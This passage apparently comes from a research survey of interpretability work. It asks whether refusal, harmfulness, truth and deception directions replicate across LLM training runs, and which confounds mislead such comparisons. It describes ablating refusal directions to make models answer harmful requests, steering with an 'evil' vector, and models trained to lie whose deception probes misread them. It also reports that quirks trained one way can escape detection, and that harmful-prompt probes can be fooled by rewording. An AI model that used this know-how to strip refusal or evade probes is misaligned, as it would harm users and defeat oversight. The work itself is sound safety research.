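Suppose M's scores have a standard deviation of 4 and a prompt has z_M = 0.5 and z_O = −0.25. The edit then adds 4 × (−0.75) = −3 units along M's refusal direction, which makes M less likely to refuse this prompt. The edit uses only one number per prompt from O, z_O, and never adds O's direction to M's activations, so the experiment needs no map between the two activation spaces.

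The team measured how far the edited model, M′, had moved towards O. They took the agreement between copies of one run as the most that an edit could achieve:

closure = [r(M′, O) − r(M, O)] / [r(M, copy of M) − r(M, O)]

If the edit raises the correlation with O from 0.82 to 0.90, and M correlates with its own copy at 0.984, the edit closes 0.08 of a 0.164 gap, so the closure is about 0.49. Across twelve ordered pairs of models, closure averaged 0.492 and ranged from 0.395 to 0.622. The first three pairs averaged 0.483. The team then registered a prediction before testing the other nine, which averaged 0.495.

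The edit depends on giving each prompt the right score. When the team assigned O's scores to the wrong prompts, the closure was −1.229, which means M became much less like O. Scores from a copy of O worked as well as O's own. The edit hardly changed M's average non-refusal rate, so its effect did not come from making M refuse more or less overall.

About half of the difference between two runs therefore follows from how strongly each prompt activates the refusal direction at one layer. The rest could come from other directions, other layers or a nonlinear process that the edit can't reproduce. For the half that the edit accounts for, the runs seem to use a similar mechanism, but the same prompts trigger it more strongly in one run than in the other. A study that only ablated each model's refusal direction would show that the direction replicates but would not detect this difference.

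### Limits of the grid

The transplant, like the rotation test, covers one data recipe and three base models. Most of the confidence intervals for these experiments account for variation across prompts but not across pretraining runs, so they understate the uncertainty about a fourth run.

Every model in the study also comes from the DataDecide family and has at most a billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants. Larger models might agree more from run to run, but the gap at a billion parameters is only slightly smaller than at 150 million, and that difference is too small to extrapolate from. Testing this takes a lot of compute because it requires several complete pretraining runs of the same recipe. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained ten seven-billion-parameter models from different initial weights, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each.

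### Other suites that vary the corpus

A few other projects have trained models that differ only in their data or seed, mostly to study something other than safety directions. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 American Physical Society abstract by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, describes 1.7-billion-parameter models that differ in initial weights, data order or data subset. The models' output distributions differ but become more similar as training continues. Longer training might therefore also make runs more similar in how they handle jailbreaks, but the abstract covers output distributions and task abilities, not safety directions.

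*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of models' pretraining text. This kept the knowledge out of the models, and further training did not easily restore it. The paper contrasts this result with studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, which sometimes left models easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. One possible reason is that a model must be trained on some harmful text to recognise it. If so, pretraining on very little harmful text might also change the directions for harmfulness and refusal. DataDecide's recipes were not designed to test this.

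A small change in the corpus can also affect how well refusal survives later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining a partly trained OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters in six branches. Each branch used 500 million tokens from a different kind of source, about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. After identical fine-tuning, the branches refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. The team then trained all six on general preference data, which weakened refusal. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the branch trained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the branch trained on safety-related text.

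The safety text helped only if it came last, and the effect also appeared in a Pythia model. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for the later training but not for the branches, so some of the difference between two branches could be due to chance in that last stretch of pretraining. Their main results are about behaviour, but the design would also suit a study of refusal directions. The branches share most of their training, so they may still share coordinates, in which case comparing them would not require a rotation map.

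One of these suites does include a safety probe. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on text rated safe. For the others, the training data also included harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some versions, a special marker inside harmful text. These additions began at the start of training, after 20% or after 60%.

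For each model, the team trained linear probes on final-layer activations to tell safe web text from harmful web text. The probes worked across the different corpora, but they separated the two classes more cleanly when the safety data had started earlier, especially with the marker. The marker may explain part of this, since it teaches the model to label harmful text directly. An earlier start also means more safety data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

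It is also unclear how much of the variation comes from the training run. Sam and colleagues report the spread of their behavioural results over five seeds, but this spread vanishes when the models generate text deterministically, so it reflects the sampling of replies rather than repeated pretraining. In DataDecide, a new run of the same recipe changed how individual prompts scored along a refusal direction, so differences between single models need to be compared with differences between runs of the same recipe.

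These probes detect harmful content, which is only one of the concepts in the earlier sections. No study of this kind seems to have looked for truthfulness, deception or sycophancy directions. Truth directions appear in base models, so researchers could search for them in DataDecide's 75 base models without training the models further. For behaviours that depend on post-training, such as capitulation, they could use the post-trained models that Chang and colleagues have released.

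## Models that isolate the tokenizer, the training stage or the post-training

The DataDecide models all share a tokenizer, and Chang and colleagues gave them the same post-training, except in one experiment that used different safety data. Researchers need other sets of models to study the effects of the tokenizer and post-training, or to find out when a direction forms during training.

### Tokenizers

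*TokSuite* is a set of fourteen pretrained models that use different tokenizers but have the same architecture, dataset, training budget and initial weights. The accompanying benchmark measures how well they handle realistic variations in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text. A larger set, *Tokenizer ablations* (Meister, 2026), has 220 models that use 94 different tokenizers and range from 0.22 to 1.27 billion parameters. Within each training set-up, the models are trained on the same documents in the same order.

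Even in these sets, changing the tokenizer also changes how much text fits into the model's context window, because the same document becomes a different number of tokens. The vocabulary size also affects the number of parameters, because each entry needs one vector at the input and another at the output. In Meister's larger models, where these vectors have 1,536 numbers, increasing the vocabulary from 64,000 to 200,000 entries would add about 418 million parameters (136,000 × 1,536 × 2).

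Both projects were designed to measure performance, not to find safety directions. Their models are base models, so a study of refusal would first have to post-train them. A truth direction would be easier to test. A researcher could extract one from each *TokSuite* model using the activations at the end of the same true and false statements. If a truth direction worked in all fourteen models, the tokenizer would be unlikely to explain failures to replicate between released models.

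If it worked in only some of them, the cause might be the tokenizer or ordinary variation between training runs. The shared initial weights don't remove this variation, since in the DataDecide models they did not make two runs agree more. The test would therefore need several runs with the same tokenizer. Meister's set has up to nine models per tokenizer and records each model's seed, but a researcher would have to check which models differ only in the seed.

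The tokenizer could also affect a direction by changing the token at which researchers read it. For example, one tokenizer may give a final full stop its own token, while another merges it with the character before it. Chang and colleagues found that a supposed harmfulness direction can simply track the instruction's final token. A method with this weakness could give different results under a new tokenizer even if the model's representation of harm stayed the same.

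### Trait vectors during pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracts directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It then repeats the study on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex who either has the trait or has its opposite, and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. A second language model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence. The trait vector v is the difference of means between the two sets of continuations, after removing any that scored too low. To steer a model, the team used

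x′ = x + cμv/‖v‖

where μ is the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer. If μ is 40 and c is 0.5, the added vector has a length of 20. This scaling makes the strength comparable between checkpoints, whose activations differ in length.

In OLMo-3, usable trait vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. The true onset may be earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text that shows the trait. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The effects were modest: at the end of pretraining, steering with the evil vector raised the average evil score by about 13 points out of 100, from a baseline below 2.

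Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant. No map was necessary because the assistant came from the same training run. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so the direction changed considerably, although 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above chance for 4,096-dimensional activations.

Some of this change is no larger than the effect of rewording the prompts. The team extracted the evil vector separately from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. At the same checkpoint, the three vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each could steer the model on the other formats. A low cosine similarity between vectors from two training stages is therefore weak evidence that the later stage has a new mechanism.

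Post-training changed how strongly the vectors worked. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example replies, weakened only the impolite vector's effect. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Reinforcement learning then changed these effects little.

The sycophancy vector is based on a broad definition of sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true. In one prompt, a friend asks Alex whether a business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes. A sycophantic answer could combine agreement with praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for these two behaviours in the chat models they studied, so the vector's early onset doesn't show when each direction forms.

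### OLMo-3 and Apertus as a pair

OLMo-3 and Apertus are a useful pair because both have openly documented corpora and public checkpoints. Researchers can look up what kinds of text each model had been trained on before a vector appeared or changed, which is impossible when a developer keeps the corpus secret.

Apertus already had trait vectors at its earliest available checkpoint, after 210 billion of 15 trillion tokens (1.4%). Vectors from pretraining also steered its assistant version. These results support the finding that trait vectors form early and survive post-training, but they cannot confirm that the vectors appear as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining, because no checkpoint from that point was available.

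The results for Apertus also differed from those for OLMo-3. In Apertus, evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant, while impolite and sycophantic vectors mostly transferred better. Steering towards humour worked better in Apertus than in OLMo-3. As pretraining went on, OLMo-3's sycophantic continuations sidestepped problematic views less often, but Apertus's showed no such trend.

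The two models differ in data, tokenizer, architecture and training schedule, so these differences in results can't be attributed to the corpora. The agreement is easier to interpret because it held despite all four. Some of it may still come from the shared prompts, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest partly explain why evil and sycophancy take similar forms in both models.

### Refusal before and after post-training

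Refusal seems to depend more on post-training than these traits do. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the refusal direction of the OLMo-3-7B assistant with a direction extracted from its base model using the same contrast. The cosine similarity between them was 0.155, while 95% of random directions with a realistic covariance stayed below 0.070. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

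Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99 in both models, so noise doesn't explain the low cosine. The precursor didn't move towards the assistant's refusal direction late in pretraining. Across 13 checkpoints, its cosine with its final form rose from 0.93 to 1, but its cosine with the refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

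Directions that separate moral from neutral text developed much earlier. Their cosine similarity with their fully trained form was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not rotate them further.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training creates a largely new refusal direction. The cosines support this, but the early trait vectors show that a direction can still steer a model after its cosine has fallen to 0.3. A stronger test would steer the assistant with the base model's direction and measure whether it refuses more. Chang and colleagues say it is unsettled whether refusal has an internal structure before post-training.

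Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tracked refusal across the released training stages of OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its difference-of-means direction had almost no effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful prompts, and ablation reduced refusal. Ablation had a much larger effect after DPO and the later stages, although the direction stayed closely aligned with its final form. Two models can have similar refusal directions but depend on them to different degrees. As Labunets notes, the stages differ in objective, data and training length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

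### Effective dimensions at the template token

Many refusal studies read activations at the template token just before the reply, where large cosines can arise by chance. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effective number of dimensions there with the participation ratio:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the activations' main axes. If the variance is spread evenly over three axes, the ratio is 3. At this token it was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B.

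With 14.7 effective dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√14.7 = 0.26, compared with 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.4 at this token could easily be due to chance. The number of effective dimensions is low in all four models.

The models differed more in what refusal responds to. In pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson replaced parts of one request's activations with those from the other. In OLMo-3, replacing only the part along 16 moral directions reproduced 24% of the full effect on refusal and 66% of the effect on moral judgement. A similar test in Llama reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a broader range of moral content in Llama. But the models in the study differ in lineage, size and tokenizer, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges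 that the comparison can't show which difference matters.

### The last stretch of pretraining

Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, but the text they are trained on just before it can affect how long refusal lasts. Lu and colleagues found this with preference training, and again with reinforcement learning that taught two of their branches to find greatest common divisors. Refusal fell by 16.9 percentage points in the branch trained on web text just before post-training and by 6.1 points in the branch trained on safety text, although both learned the arithmetic task equally well.

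Two further branches, trained on the same web and safety text in opposite orders, provide the evidence that the safety text has to come last. After preference training, refusal of one set of harmful requests fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first.

Safety text helped less in models with more prior training. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, by 3.0 points after 504 billion and by about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. A difference of 500 million tokens at the end of training is therefore unlikely to explain much of the variation between released models trained on trillions of tokens.

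### Truth probes before and after post-training

Post-training can also change a model's answers while its internal truth signal stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on negated statements. Two base models answered "False" almost every time, even though probes on their activations separated true from false statements about as well as the test could measure. SFT corrected the answers, and the probes remained equally accurate. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern.

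The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged negated statements perfectly, so post-training had nothing to correct. Someone who compared only base models' answers might conclude that some base models don't represent the truth of negated statements. On statements about diverse facts, OLMo 3's answers and probes both became less accurate after post-training, so the internal signal isn't always stable.

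### Different post-training on one base model

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal directions after three kinds of post-training: SFT, SFT that includes reasoning, and ORPO (a preference method). It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. In Gemma, the three directions became more alike again between layers 13 and 21. In later layers, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72. Chang and colleagues trained copies of a different and much smaller model, changing only the post-training seed, and the copies' directions had an average cosine of 0.947. The post-training method thus seems to affect the direction more than the seed does.

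The wording of the refusals in the training data also matters. Labunets proposes that refusal collapses onto a single direction partly because so many refusals begin with the same token, which makes the training updates point in similar directions. The stable rank of a matrix M measures how concentrated its rows are:

stable rank = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

This is the matrix's total squared size divided by its squared size along its strongest direction, so it equals 1 when all the rows lie along one line. For a table that records the first token of each refusal, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", 1.25 if 80% do, and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first tokens.

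To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned several versions of the OLMo-2-1B assistant to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of distinct opening tokens in the training refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across versions. Labunets tested each version after it reached a refusal rate of at least 60% on the questions. With more varied openings, the activations behind refusal had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction reduced refusal less.

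This might help explain why ablating one direction works much better in some released models than in others, since developers may differ in how much they vary their refusals. But the experiment covers only one small model and harmless questions, and Labunets doesn't expect varied wording to be a complete defence.

### The Model Organism Lottery

*The Model Organism Lottery* tests more broadly how training affects what researchers can find inside a model. It uses three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a military topic comes up. The researchers trained each quirk into OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B using seven methods.

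One method, called integrated DPO, builds the quirk into the preference data used for the assistant's ordinary post-training. The other six further train a finished assistant on preference pairs, example conversations or documents that convey the quirk, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The researchers also trained 96 student models on replies from teacher models that showed a quirk, and each student had a different base model from its teacher.

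The researchers matched the versions for how often they showed a quirk, mostly to within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. They then used four techniques to look for the quirk in activations on unrelated prompts. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often the oracle led to a correct description of the quirk.

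| Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The integrated models were also among the hardest to interpret when the researchers steered with the average difference between the trained and original models' activations. The other methods had no consistent ranking. Submarine models trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret than those trained on existing data, though they showed the quirk equally often.

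Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with OLMo models, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The order of the training data mattered much less than the method, but the researchers tested this only on the cake facts, which were hard to detect in any case.

None of the four techniques uses a contrast set, because they are meant to find behaviours the researcher doesn't yet know about. A difference of means for a known quirk might have worked in many of the models where these techniques failed. The results therefore apply most directly to searches for unknown behaviours. If such a search finds deception in one developer's model but not in another's, the second model may be just as deceptive but have learned the behaviour in a way that makes it harder to detect.

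## Confounds that make agreement or disagreement uninformative

When a search finds a behaviour in one model but not in another, the models may differ or the search may have failed. Agreement can also be ambiguous, because a result in a second model supports a finding only if that result would be less likely if the finding were false. Suppose a harmfulness probe has a 95% chance of scoring well in a new model if models represent harm as claimed, and a 90% chance if the probe only responds to how people word harmful prompts. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a good score raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only about 51%.

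A confound is anything other than the finding itself that could produce the result. Two confounds covered earlier create false agreement: similarity scores that rise with a model's width and depth, and flexible maps that can build the target's direction by themselves. Others also create false agreement, and some hide a finding that holds in both models.

### Shared lineage

Models can share a base model, a developer's data or a teacher model, and any peculiarity of the shared source will tend to appear in all of them. Testing thirteen models from five families therefore provides fewer than thirteen independent tests.

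Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, averaged each model's refusal directions over its middle layers and compared the averages of seven original models with those of models derived from them. The cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 after quantization, 0.68 to 0.93 after fine-tuning, and 0.67 to 0.79 after merging, which combines the weights of several models. In a larger test, they used the directions to match all 76 derived models to the right family. Cosines between independently trained models were close to zero. This doesn't show that those models refuse in different ways, because separate training runs have different coordinates. But the high cosines between original and derived models show that a derived model is a poor test of whether a finding generalises.

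A standard formula shows how much related models are worth. If researchers average a measurement over n models, and the values for any two models correlate at ρ, the average is only as precise as one from

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 models, and even with a correlation of 0.1 they count as 5.3. The right value of ρ for refusal or deception directions is unknown, so a count of models says little about the strength of the evidence.

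Models can also resemble each other without sharing any weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts, mostly unfinished factual statements, and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens near the end of each model. Its similarity score is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over prompts. Because some tokens are common whatever the prompt, it also subtracted the overlap between lists for mismatched prompts.

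| What the two models share | Overlap | Overlap after subtraction | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text but no weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Weights (a fine-tuned model and its base) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Model family, but not size | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Developer, but one generation apart | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Nothing on record | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

Models that shared only their training text were at least as similar as a fine-tuned model and its base. The three pairs in the top row all come from the Pythia suite, but other developers' models trained on the same corpus were also similar to Pythia. At the final output, the corrected overlap with Pythia was 0.43 for RWKV-4, which has a recurrent architecture, and 0.35 for Cerebras-GPT, which has a different tokenizer. The overlap was 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship.

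These scores mostly measure factual knowledge, and shared text may matter less for safety behaviour. In the DataDecide models, sharing a recipe barely raised the correlation between two runs' responses to jailbreaks, while sharing safety data raised it far more.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can also make students of the same teacher more alike. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Wu and colleagues compared this student with DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. The first token of the student's reply matched DeepSeek-V3's usual choice on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the training seems to have moved the student towards its teacher. However, students as a group did not stand out clearly from other models (p = 0.13), and two Qwen3 models not counted as students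 in the study matched DeepSeek-V3 on 86% of prompts. Distillation is hard to detect from such scores, so researchers may not know that two models share a teacher.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

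Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But on the larger leaderboard, having the same developer also raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after the team controlled for these factors, so agreement between two strong models from different developers may also be weaker evidence than it seems.

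The team also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The team knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so published model descriptions may not be enough to establish that two models are independent.

### Accidents in a shared contrast set

Researchers usually reuse the same contrast set in every model they study. If its two classes differ in some irrelevant way, the direction found in each model can reflect that difference.

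Chang and colleagues found such an accident when they computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of each instruction. In their data, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word rather than, for instance, a full stop, compared with only 19% of the harmless ones. The team then measured how much of the variance in the direction's scores the final token explained. Suppose two prompts that end in a full stop score 1.0 and 1.2, and two that end in a word score 5.0 and 5.2. The difference between the group averages, 1.1 and 5.1, accounts for 99.8% of the variance. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the final token explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the real scores.

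Without this check, the harmfulness direction would have appeared to replicate very well. In 21 of the 25 data recipes, scores from separate pretraining runs correlated at about 0.99, well above the correlations for the refusal direction. The correlation fell to 0.74 when the team subtracted the average score for each final token, which would leave −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 in the example.

The other four runs would have looked like failures to replicate. In those runs, the final token explained only 3% to 5% of the variance, and scores correlated at 0.13 to 0.18 with those of other runs of the same recipe. It is unknown what the direction responds to in these four runs. The same accident can create agreement among most models and disagreement with a few.

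The refusal direction, which the team read at a later token, was less affected. The instruction's final token explained 19% to 57% of the variance in its scores, and subtracting the averages barely changed the link between refusal scores and behaviour (from 0.575 to 0.580).

Phrasing can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was above 98% in every model when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, was also usually more than 95% accurate.

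The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In one model from each family, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased some of these harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes in all three families had learned to classify a style of request as malicious.

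The training data contained few harmless prompts phrased like the malicious ones, so the probes could succeed without using a representation of harm. Their results are therefore not evidence that the models lack one. A probe trained on better-matched prompts might find it in the same activations.

Single words can also raise refusal rates. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took 130 prompts that eight models had all been answering and added one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of each. Refusal rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. If the harmful half of a contrast set contains many such words, a refusal direction may reflect the models' sensitivity to vocabulary as well as their judgement of the requests. Ablating the direction would still reduce refusal, so an intervention alone does not rule out this explanation.

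### Template tokens in a fitted map

When researchers fit a map between two chat models, each prompt contributes the same template tokens. These tokens can make up a large share of the data, and many refusal directions also come from them.

Chang and colleagues fitted their rotation between pretraining runs on 12,691 pairs of activations, about half of them from template tokens. For the models built on one of the three base models, the rotated refusal direction aligned with the receiving model's own at 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. When they refitted the rotation without the template tokens, the alignment fell to between 0.12 and 0.30.

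This drop could mean either that the full fit overstates how much the runs have in common or that the restricted fit understates it. The team fitted the rotation on harmful and harmless instructions, which may differ strongly at the template tokens, so the full fit may have matched the two refusal directions directly. But the directions came from template tokens, so a rotation fitted only on other tokens may be inaccurate there. In either case, the alignment depends on which tokens the researchers used for the fit, so a single figure cannot show that two models share a direction.

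### Labels that coincide

A probe cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in its training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), this confound produces the same false conclusion in three model families.

The experiment is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe for the secret value on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals.

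With allies, the true value and the correct move in the game are always the same, so a truth probe and a probe for the correct move receive identical labels and become the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. The AUROCs on rival conversations must therefore add up to 1:

AUROC for the correct move = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006, which by the identity is the same as an AUROC of 0.994 for a probe of the correct move. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true value with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score is not evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied.

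The misleading result replicated in all three models tested. In trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B that lied to rivals at least 99.6% of the time, the ally-trained probes had AUROCs between 0.000 and 0.056. A researcher who surveyed these models using only those probes would have found consistent evidence that deception erases a model's internal representation of the truth, but the second kind of probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all three.

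The better probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it rather than a belief. The original conclusion is still wrong, because the truth could be recovered from the activations.

Deception probes trained on instruction pairs have a related problem. Their label records whether the prompt told the model to deceive, which may differ from whether the model lied. If half of the prompts ask for honesty and half ask for deception, the two labels agree on a share

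½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

of the cases where a lie is possible, where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. A model that lies 0% of the time when told to be honest and 100% when told to deceive gives an agreement of 1, so nothing in the data separates lying from being told to lie. If the rates are 10% and 60%, the agreement is 0.75. The same prompts can therefore train a probe for somewhat different things in an obedient model and a less obedient one.

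In a further control, Jayabahu inserted replies that did not mention the secret value, so none of them was a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. Probes can therefore reach a high AUROC on instruction pairs, even in many models, without detecting lies.

### A shared judge

Most of these studies use a language model as a judge to label replies as refusals, lies or sycophancy. If the judge makes the same mistake about two models' replies, the models will seem to behave more alike than they do.

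On the hand-labelled replies from Chang and colleagues, non-refusal rates for models from separate pretraining runs correlated across prompts at 0.570 when the WildGuard classifier labelled the replies and at 0.479 when humans did. For copies of one run, the correlations were 0.773 and 0.635. The classifier's correlations could be higher because it makes the same errors on different models' replies, although inconsistent human labels would also lower the human figures.

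A second classifier can reveal some of the errors. In an audit, WildGuard was right 91% to 95% of the time when it agreed with Qwen3Guard, and only about 40% of the time when it disagreed. But both classifiers made some of the same mistakes.

The judge may also share a lineage with the models it assesses. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the answers of others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overestimate tended to be larger for models from the judge's own developer.

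### Behaviour missing from the second model

Methods that extract a direction from a behaviour need the behaviour to occur. Suppose a harmful prompt adds a vector H to the activation and a refusal adds a vector R. If the model refuses a share p of the harmful prompts and a share q of the harmless ones, the difference of means is

H + (p − q)R

Suppose the harmfulness vector H and the refusal vector R have the same length and are at right angles. The direction the method finds then has a cosine of 0.67 with R in a model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, but only 0.10 in a model that refuses 15% and 5%. Both models have the same refusal vector, but in the second the method finds almost only harmfulness. This may be part of why Ivanova's Bashkir and Tajik directions worked poorly.

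Jayabahu also trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that each learned to give rivals a single fixed answer, whatever the secret value. These answers happened to be false 46.5% and 53.5% of the time, so the averages look like partial deception. The ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 in these models, compared with 0.006 in Gemma.

Most of the apparent difference between the Gemma and Llama probe results came from whether the models had learned to lie according to the secret value. When Jayabahu trained the same Llama model with a larger step and batch size, it did learn this behaviour, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.056. The probe results alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that Gemma represents deception differently from Llama.

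### Layers and token positions that do not correspond

A direction can exist in two models but be easiest to find at different layers or token positions. Chang and colleagues applied Arditi and colleagues' conditions for selecting a refusal direction across 16 layers and 7 token positions. The most successful combination of layer and position met the conditions in only five of the twelve models, although the models shared an architecture, a tokenizer, a training corpus and a chat template. In five models, no combination passed until the team dropped the condition that ablation must leave replies to harmless prompts almost unchanged.

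The choice of position affects how well the finding appears to replicate. When the team ablated the direction from the position that worked in the most models, non-refusal of plain harmful requests at least doubled in ten of the twelve models. In the other two, it rose by factors of 1.9 and 1.8, but by factors of about 4 when the team used each model's best position.

Choosing the best position separately for each model can also lead researchers to greatly underestimate the difference between runs when they compare scores. At the common position, the correlation between refusal scores was 0.401 higher for copies of one run than for separate runs. At each model's own best position, it was only 0.101 higher. The best positions ranged from the last token to the seventh from last, so even two copies of a run could have their scores read at different tokens.

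Matching layers by relative depth does not fully solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues compared each model's 20 most likely tokens three quarters of the way through its layers with the 20 most likely in its final output. In Qwen3, the overlap fell from 0.39 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 0.01 in the largest (32 billion). Of these two, only the smallest had partly formed its final predictions by that depth. In three Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data in the same way, the overlap stayed between 0.44 and 0.47, so size alone does not seem to cause the drop.

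Chat templates can also put different kinds of tokens at the same position in different models. Zhang and colleagues read activations at the last two tokens before the reply. In the Qwen3.5 models these tokens close an empty space reserved for reasoning, while in Llama, Gemma and Phi they belong to a header that announces the assistant's turn. Jayabahu notes that the third token from the end is a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma because their headers differ in length. Zhang and colleagues still found a direction that changed refusal in all eight of their models, so the mismatch is not always serious. But if a direction had failed only in Qwen, the template could have been the cause.

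### Steering strengths in different units

Adding a steering vector of the same length can have a stronger effect in one model than in another, because the length of activations varies between models. A vector of length 20 is 50% as long as the activations in a model where they have length 40, but only 5% as long in a model where they have length 400. The direction might seem useless in the second model only because the vector was too short relative to the activations.

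*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), a comparison of steering across model families, notes that activation vectors are longer in larger models, but that researchers conventionally report steering strengths without adjusting for this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the same strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Giving all steering vectors the same length does not solve the problem because, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out, the activations they are added to still differ in scale between layers and models.

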